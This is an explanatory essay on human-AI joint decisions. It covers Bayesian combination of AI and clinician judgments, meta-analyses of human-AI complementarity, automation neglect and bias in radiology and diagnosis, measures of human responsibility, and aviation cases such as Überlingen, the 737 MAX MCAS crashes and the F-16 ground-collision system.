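The AI is nine times as likely to flag a patient with the disease as one without it (0.9/0.1), so a positive result from the AI alone raises the odds of disease from 1/9 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. If the reader's result is negative, it multiplies those odds by 0.25 (0.2/0.8), and the probability falls to 20 per cent. If it is positive, it multiplies them by 4, and the probability rises to 80 per cent.

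This calculation assumes that the AI and the reader make their errors independently. They may not, because they look at the same scan, and a harmless shadow that misleads one can mislead the other. The table shows what could happen to 1,000 patients with independent errors and with correlated errors. The AI and the reader are each as accurate in one case as in the other, but they share more of their errors in the correlated case.

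| AI | Reader | Independent errors: patients with / without the disease | Probability of disease | Correlated errors: patients with / without the disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72 / 18 | 80% | 75 / 75 | 50% |
| Yes | No | 18 / 72 | 20% | 15 / 15 | 50% |
| No | Yes | 8 / 162 | 5% | 5 / 105 | 5% |
| No | No | 2 / 648 | 0.3% | 5 / 705 | 0.7% |

With these correlated errors, a patient with a positive result from the AI has a 50 per cent probability of disease whatever the reader concludes. The reader's opinion adds no information about those patients, even though the reader is correct for 80 per cent of patients overall.

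If missing a case is twice as bad as treating a healthy patient, then under the rule used for recalls in breast screening, a doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. If the errors are independent, that means treating only the patients whom both the doctor and the AI have flagged. This misses 28 cases and treats 18 healthy patients, so the harm is 28 × 2 + 18 = 74. That is much better than following the AI alone, which would miss 10 cases and treat 90 healthy patients, for a harm of 110.

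If the errors are correlated, the same rule misses 25 cases and treats 75 healthy patients, for a harm of 125. That is worse than following the AI alone, which still has a harm of 110. Testing the AI and the reader separately would not reveal this, because their individual accuracy is the same whether or not their errors are correlated. Detecting it requires measuring how often they are wrong about the same patients.

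Even if a person and a machine make independent errors, they may not decide better together than either would alone, because the second opinion must also be able to change the decision. Suppose missing a case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of disease is above about 9 per cent, so the doctor should treat everyone the AI flags, including those with a 20 per cent chance, and nobody it clears, including those with a 5 per cent chance. In this example, the second opinion matters only if a missed case is less than 4 times or more than about 20 times as bad as a needless treatment.

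*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives general conditions under which people and machines decide better together than apart, and finds that these can be surprisingly strict. In its tests on real-world forecasting questions, current models did not naturally meet them. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

The evidence from medical diagnosis is more encouraging. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed most reliably because people and AI made systematically different errors. However, the cases were written descriptions, and doctors seeing real patients have other information that might change which errors they share with AI.

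### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, the usual starting point for this question, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

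The same researchers have since built a system that updates the analysis automatically. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The two analyses share almost no studies, but their main results are similar:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
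| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 compare with AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination. Even if a person and an AI are equally accurate, one will score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. This can explain a small shortfall when the two are close in accuracy, but it matters much less when one is far better, as with the hotel reviews.

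The results also differed widely between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The participants who were good at identifying birds could recognise many of the AI's mistakes, while those who were poor at detecting fake reviews often overruled the AI when it was right.

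Combinations also did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. The negative result is more relevant because most medical and military decisions in this field involve choosing from options.

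Dividing the work may be better than having both partners make the whole decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, too few to tell. The 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone. It also found more augmentation where the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as suggestions for experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and because the analysis did not correct for testing many factors at once.

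AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. However, two models can make the same mistake. The result on complementarity comes from just 54 experiments, and excluding the eight with the most unusual results reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20.

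Reviews of medical studies reach similar but less precise conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI could help clinicians but that teams of clinicians and AI rarely achieved full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first made their own judgement.

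Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies by June 2025. In two of them, clinicians with a language model scored on average about 5 percentage points higher on diagnosis and management than clinicians without one. But in a new setting, Wang and colleagues would expect anything from 32 points lower to 41 points higher, so a hospital can infer very little from this average. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

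### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated why people fail to benefit from useful information they receive, which these averages do not explain. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied what the radiologists saw alongside each X-ray: an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

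Some radiologists assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Others assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers compared all answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. When participants saw the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the expert opinion.

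The AI's average effect on radiologists' accuracy was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of disease, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Extra information would never make someone less accurate on average if they combined it correctly with what they already had, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

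Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a simple equation:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the number by which its result should multiply the odds, such as the 9 in the example above. Someone who weighs both sources correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave far too little weight to the AI. The researchers call this automation neglect.

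In the earlier example, a reader who says no puts the odds of disease at (1/9) × 0.25 = 1/36, a probability of about 3 per cent. If the AI then says yes and the errors are independent, the probability should rise to 20 per cent. With the radiologists' weights, the odds are 9^0.26 × (1/36)^0.88, or about 0.076, so the probability rises only to 7 per cent.

Underweighting the AI would reduce its benefit but would not make anyone less accurate. The losses in accuracy arose because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

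Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of disease at 40 per cent, while an AI that analysed the same shadow puts it at 30 per cent. The AI's figure may mean that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, in which case the radiologist should lower the estimate. But if only 10 per cent of patients have the disease, a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence will raise the estimate, because 30 per cent is above that rate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, although combining the two assessments correctly would have lowered them.

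The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. This goes further than the Swedish screening trial, in which a radiologist still read every scan. Even combining the two perfectly would have brought only a modest improvement. The AI's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it, was 0.85, and an ideal combination would have reached 0.88. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

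These findings call for some caution. The study judged accuracy against expert opinion rather than confirmed disease, although the main results held under several other standards. The researchers had not planned the belief-updating analysis in advance. The AI was an academic system from 2019, and the radiologists had seen only 50 example cases with its output before they started. They might use such a system better after months of working with it and learning which of its predictions were wrong. The neglect was also not universal, since about 48 per cent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

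### What happens when the advice is wrong

The same person can show automation neglect and also trust machines too much, although the two seem contradictory. Someone who gives every prediction about a quarter of the weight it deserves loses most of the benefit when the prediction is right, and still shifts their judgment in the wrong direction when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically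 significant errors planted by the researchers. About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course evidently did not teach the physicians to catch every error. But the trial had no group without AI, so the difference between the groups could reflect harm from the wrong suggestions, benefit from the right ones, or both. The trial also cannot show how much harm to expect in a clinic, which depends on how often the model is wrong. The experts who reviewed Penda's red warnings, for example, found few of them unsafe or inappropriate. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, however, mentions that long shifts may contribute to uncritical acceptance, an effect that invented cases are unlikely to reproduce.

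Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI are less easily misled by it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the human or AI adviser was said to be also affected the results.

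Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. The experiment partly supports this, but it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned. Those who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education. If the pattern applies to individuals, a short introduction to AI could make complete beginners more prone to automation bias. The participants were also members of the public, whereas soldiers learn about a particular system from the organisation that uses it, as when the US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the Patriot system.

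### Colonoscopy without the AI

Even if AI improves a doctor's decisions, routine use could make the doctor worse at making them without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen.

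Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after this change, between September 2021 and March 2022. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

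This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres during those months, such as healthier patients or busier doctors, could have contributed. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found, so even a small change in patients' ages could have affected the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of detection were still 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI. But they could not rule out differences they had not measured, and they stressed the limits of an observational study in a press release published by Scimex.

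The drop appeared within a few months, among experienced doctors, so they may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off. Reminding doctors to concentrate might solve that problem, whereas lost skill would require practice. Testing the same doctors again after a period without AI could help distinguish the two explanations.

A later study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents it as a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from the software over time. Both learning and deskilling are plausible, because software that highlights a growth can teach doctors what to look for or let them rely on it instead of looking. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether doctors search the image before the software marks it.

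If doctors' unassisted work gets worse after they start using AI, studies of augmentation become harder to interpret. Suppose doctors using AI find an adenoma in 30 per cent of colonoscopies. The apparent benefit would be 1.6 percentage points compared with the Polish doctors' earlier unassisted rate of 28.4 per cent, but 7.6 points compared with their later rate of 22.4 per cent. Six of those 7.6 points would come from the decline in unassisted work.

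### Better models, the same people

Complementarity can disappear when the AI improves, even if the people it works with are as good as before. Suppose the AI's sensitivity and specificity in the earlier example rise from 90 to 99 per cent, while the reader's stay at 80. A positive result from the AI now multiplies the odds of disease by 99. If the reader disagrees, the odds are (1/9) × 99 × 0.25 = 2.75, and the probability of disease is 73 per cent, up from 20.

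With the better AI, the reader can change the best decision only if missing a case is less than about 0.4 times or more than about 220 times as bad as a needless treatment. With the weaker AI, the limits were 4 and 20. For most purposes, the reader has stopped contributing to accuracy. Augmentation has still increased, because a reader gains more by following the better AI. A hospital that measured only augmentation would therefore see growing benefits from teamwork even as the reader contributed less to accuracy.

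This matches the finding that human–AI combinations did better than either partner alone where people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The figures of 0.23 and 0.35 in the two meta-analyses do not show that the shortfall has grown over time, because their confidence intervals overlap and they come from different tasks. Both analyses also lag behind current systems because they include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish.

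People can keep contributing if they have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment this was the clinical history, which is hard to use for training because of privacy law and the work of preparing the records. A model that could read both the history and the X-ray would remove much of that advantage. The clinical officer in Nairobi heard an unusual heart sound that no model could have known about until she wrote it in her notes. Human sensing may therefore remain useful for longer than human evaluation in some kinds of work, at least until the machine has an instrument that collects the same information.

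Better training could also help people use the information they already have. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist assisted by AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment. This potential gain also depends on the model, so a hospital that changes versions would need to retest the AI alone, the staff alone and the two together, and check which errors the staff and the AI now share.

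## How much of a joint decision comes from the human?

A doctor who accepts every diagnosis a program suggests still has the authority to decide, but may make very little difference to the treatment. Soltanzadeh, who defines agency as impact, thinks that agency comes in degrees and that the program has more of it than the doctor in this case. He argues that software for diagnosis or target identification can have more influence than the doctors or commanders who simply follow it, although the person who sets the goal has traditionally seemed the most influential member of a team.

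He offers no way to calculate a degree of agency, but two existing formulas might help. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a team's behaviour across many cases is left unexplained by the machine's output. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close one person's choice came to being decisive on a particular occasion. Both pairs call the result "responsibility", meaning causal contribution.

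### What the machine leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer's measure uses entropy, which describes how hard a result is to predict. If two results are equally likely, as with a fair coin, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing that result will usually be right. If the result is certain, the entropy is zero.

The human share of a decision is:

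share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the team carries out, and Y is everything the automation sensed, calculated and selected. H(Z) is the entropy of the action before we know Y, and H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains once we do.

Suppose software in the air-defence unit labels half of all objects hostile, and the commander follows 80 per cent of its "yes" labels and 80 per cent of its "no" labels. The unit then fires at half of the objects, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the label, we can predict the commander's choice with 80 per cent confidence, so the remaining entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72. The commander's share is 0.72 / 1, or 72 per cent.

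| Labels the commander follows | Commander's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A commander who overrules one label in five has a share of nearly three quarters of the decision, so the share is not the same as the percentage of labels overruled.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how much of the decision would come from a rational operator who makes the best use of an automated weapon. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, even though the operator has the final say. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

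They also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of a decision, because the same information is available in both arrangements. But their model leaves out time. A Patriot crew with about a minute to stop an engagement may not act before the missile launches, whereas a crew that has to approve the launch can prevent it by doing nothing.

### Do people contribute as much as they should?

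Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these ideal shares with what people did. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. For half of the students the overlap was large, which made it hard for them to tell the two apart.

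Each student worked with two aids that showed a red or green light for each item. One aid classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the other 87 per cent. The students judged 100 items with each aid, and the researchers treated the first 50 mainly as practice.

| Student | Aid | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak judge | Good | 12% | 46% |
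| Good judge | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good judge | Good | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest among weak judges with the good aid, who overestimated their own ability and did worse than if they had always followed the light. A larger human share of the decision is therefore not always desirable.

The students also rated how much they had used each aid, how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, weak judges rated their own contribution at 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the good one, while good judges rated theirs at 4.9 and 3.9. These ratings followed roughly the same pattern as the measured shares, but the students' impression of how good the aid was explained more of the variation in the ratings than the measured shares.

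Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of figures before comparing them, so the match shows only that students could tell in which conditions they contributed more, not how much they contributed. The questions were also about contribution in a harmless task, and people might answer differently if they had helped to injure someone.

The ideal share also depends on whether the person and the aid's designers have the same goal. Suppose the designers care so much about catching defects that they set the good aid's threshold so that it also shows red for 65 per cent of intact items. The aid is still as good at distinguishing defective items from intact ones, but a red light now means only a 51 per cent chance of a defect, and a weak judge's ideal share rises from 12 to 73 per cent.

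### Influence or agreement?

A person can have a high share without exercising any judgement. A commander who ignores the software's labels and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because the labels do not help predict the toss. A commander who always does the opposite of what the software recommends has a share of 0, because the label predicts every choice.

Independent agreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose a doctor never sees the software's output. If the doctor and the software each classify 99 per cent of cases correctly and make their errors independently, and half of the patients have the disease, they will agree in about 98 per cent of cases. The doctor's share is then only 0.14, although the software had no influence on any decision.

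Douer and Meyer could reply that they are measuring the person's *unique* contribution, which is small here because a hospital that replaced this doctor with the software would get nearly the same decisions. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital deciding whether it needs both. But a low human share does not show that the machine was in charge, because the hospital would also get nearly the same decisions if it removed the software and kept the doctor.

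The share also gives every decision equal weight. If a commander overrules one label in a hundred, the share is about 0.08, even if each override saves an airliner. It also leaves out any goal that stays the same. The team that chose the cut-offs in the Swedish screening trial affected every scan, but the cut-offs add nothing to the entropy because they were the same for every scan. The formula is therefore of little use for comparing evaluation with goal setting, a comparison that is part of Soltanzadeh's claim.

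### Could one person have changed the result?

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. The measure does not depend on how the person usually behaves. Someone who did not help to cause the result scores zero. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter scores 1, because changing any one of their votes would change the result. If the vote was 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6.

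Suppose five reviewers consider a proposed strike and it goes ahead:

| Rule | Votes for and against | *k* | Score of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 5–0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 3–2 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Majority | 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |

The same five approvals therefore give each reviewer a score of 1 when every reviewer has a veto, and 1/3 under the other rule. These scores are not shares of a whole, since the scores of the five reviewers with vetoes add up to 5 rather than 1.

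The measure can also include software. Suppose three of the five reviewers in the majority vote had copied a program's recommendation. A different recommendation would have changed three votes and stopped the strike, so the program scores 1. Each of the three copiers scores 1/2, because changing the program's output would flip the other two copied votes and make the copier's own vote decisive. This supports Soltanzadeh's claim that software can have more impact than the people who formally decide.

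However, if a single commander approves everything the program recommends, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both the commander and the program a score of 1, because either could have prevented the strike by choosing differently. Douer and Meyer's entropy measure gives the same commander a share of zero. The results are compatible because Douer and Meyer measure the difference a person makes over many decisions, while Chockler and Halpern measure the difference the person could have made to this one. A command needs the entropy measure to find out whether its approval step is working, while an inquiry into who could have stopped a particular strike needs Chockler and Halpern's.

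Some evidence suggests that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged members of a group that had played a counting game. The measure predicted these judgements better than asking only whether each member's own answer had changed the result, and better than a rule based on how far off each answer was.

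The score depends on how the analyst models the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her score is 1 if the analyst allows for the possibility that Billy throws but misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules this out because Billy never misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical, but analysts can disagree about what is normal too.

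Douer and Meyer object that this kind of measure requires a known set of actions and a known result, whereas a designer needs to predict a person's average contribution to future cases. They add that most people and machines neither fully replace nor fully complement each other.

### Measuring a single decision

The entropy measure cannot be applied to a single decision, because one case is not enough to determine how often a person follows the machine. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two scores for past events. One compares the probability based on all the evidence with the probabilities based on the machine's evidence alone and the person's evidence alone. The closer the first probability is to the one based on the person's evidence, the higher the human share.

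In one example, one case in five is a real signal, such as a fault or a fraud. A system's alarm alone makes a signal 72 per cent likely, while the person's observation alone makes it only 1 per cent likely. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent, which is much closer to the person's figure, so the human share of the information is 79 per cent.

This score works better than the entropy measure for independent agreement, because the machine and the person each get half if their evidence leads to the same probability. But it relies on the person combining the evidence perfectly. Someone who ignored their own observation would also get 79 per cent. The assumption can be far from true, as it was for the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions about a quarter of the proper weight.

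The other score rates how reasonable the decision was given what the person knew, so bad luck doesn't lower it. In the example, the person ignores the alarm and turns out to be wrong. But at a probability of 8 per cent, and with the assumed costs and benefits, ignoring it was still a much better choice, so the decision gets the maximum score of 1.

Most decisions score close to 0 or 1, partly because of the units chosen for the values. The formula compares exponentials of the expected values, so an option worth 1 point less than the best scores 0.37. If the analyst uses units a tenth of the size, the gap becomes 10 points and the score falls to about 0.00005, even though the decision is the same.

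### What a hospital or command would have to record

Many records show only the final decision, and sometimes the machine's advice. Consider two doctors who each assess 1,000 patients with the same software:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement agrees with the software | 850 | 550 |
| First judgement disagrees | 150 | 450 |
| Doctor then switches to the software's answer | 60 | 360 |
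| Final decision agrees with the software | 910 | 910 |

If the software gives yes and no answers equally often, and both doctors follow each answer equally often, the doctors have the same entropy share, 0.44. Yet the software changed six times as many of Doctor B's decisions as of the other doctor's. Detecting this difference requires a record of each doctor's judgement before the advice.

A useful log would contain:

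- the person's judgement before seeing the advice, preferably as a probability
- the advice as it appeared on the screen, with the software version and threshold
- the times at which the person saw the advice and decided
- the final decision
- who else could have stopped the action, and what information they relied on
- what later proved to be true

The order in which people see information matters when measuring its effect. If radiologists in the Swedish trial had recorded a judgement after seeing the risk score but before turning on the marks, it would have helped to isolate the effect of the marks, but not of the score.

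Recording a first judgement every time would take time and could reduce the benefit of the AI, since the review of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians gained more when they saw its output together with the case. A hospital could instead ask for first judgements in a random sample of cases, or hide the advice in some cases where this is safe and compare decisions made with and without it, as Penda did for one group of its clinicians.

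A military command has more basic gaps to fill in its records. Centcom could not say whether AI had played a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, and recording any advice the AI gave would answer that question. To find *k*, investigators would also need to know which reviewers relied on the same database entry, because correcting one entry could change several approvals at once.

The entropy share is meaningful only while conditions are stable, so a hospital should start a new calculation when it changes the software or while staff are still learning to use it. It should also avoid setting a target for the share, because staff could meet the target by overruling the software at random.

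Even a complete log would not be enough to determine who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1, but Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which also depends on what the doctor knew or should have known. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they consider both necessary for a moral judgement. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a similar idea of blame to people working with AI.

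## Who should have the last word when people and machines disagree?

When a person and a machine disagree, there may be only seconds to decide whose judgement prevails. Some of the best evidence on how to do this comes from aviation, because flight recorders preserve what both the software and the crew did.

### A climb and a descent over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that communicates with nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, but it does not move the controls. A controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.

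In BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), German accident investigators reconstruct the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down |
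| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not notice |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by then, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, they would probably have passed safely above. The combination of the two plans caused the collision.

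TCAS should have priority here because it coordinates both aircraft, even if its choices are no better than a controller's. Suppose each aircraft must go up or down, and they collide if both go the same way. If both crews follow TCAS, they always go opposite ways. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows a controller who doesn't know what TCAS has chosen, they have a one in two chance of going the same way. Both crews could be equally safe if they obeyed the controller, but this controller had instructed only one of them.

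The air traffic controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and his radar could not show him that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's commander could not see the Boeing's TCAS instructions either. He could have inferred them, but may not have known that TCAS normally gives the two crews opposite instructions.

The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators thought it understandable that the commander believed his decision was correct. In October 2002 they recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless it is too dangerous to comply. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS takes priority.

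Pilots do not always follow this principle. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### Software against the pilots

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down on its own when the wings seemed to be at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

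On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up using switches on his control wheel. About five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A false reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

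The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew who had flown the Lion Air aircraft the evening before did this and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several other warnings.

The Ethiopian crew had the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash, and they cut the power. But this also disabled the electric switches they needed to raise the nose. The wheel for moving the tail by hand was too hard to turn at their high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

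Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree significantly. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so far that the pilots cannot counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

### A pull-up at the last moment

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service in 2014, also takes control from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up sharply and then returns control to the pilot.

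The system's designers put doing no harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as the pull-up approaches, and the pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick.

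In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out while his instructor was calling on the radio for him to recover. If the system had needed the pilot's approval for every action, it could not have acted while he was unconscious. But it relies on a map and on data about the aircraft's position, so it might not avoid a mast that is missing from the map.

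| | TCAS at Überlingen | MCAS on the 737 MAX | F-16 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Signals between the aircraft, and the controller's radar | One angle sensor, and the pilots' instruments | Navigation equipment and a stored map, and the pilot |
| Evaluation | TCAS, the controller and the crews | MCAS and the pilots | The software, and the pilot if conscious |
| Who could veto | Either crew could disregard TCAS or the controller | The pilots could counter each push or cut the power | The pilot could override the pull-up |
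| Time | 36 seconds from the TCAS instructions to the collision | Minutes in all, but seconds to counter each push | A second or two once a pull-up is due |
| What each could see | The controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and neither crew could see the other's | The Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed, and MCAS did not treat their resistance as a sign of error | The pilot sees the pull-up approaching, but the software does not know the pilot's intentions |

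### Strong, wrong and silent

Woods calls automation "Strong and Wrong" when it has the power to act on a mistaken picture of the world. More capable machines receive more authority, so their mistakes have larger consequences. He has also criticised "strong silent" automation, which does not show people what it is doing or about to do.

MCAS had the wrong angle of attack, could move the tail, and gave the pilots no sign that it was active. TCAS gives spoken instructions and leaves the flying to the crew. The F-16 system is as powerful as MCAS, but it shows the pilot what it is about to do and gives control back within seconds.

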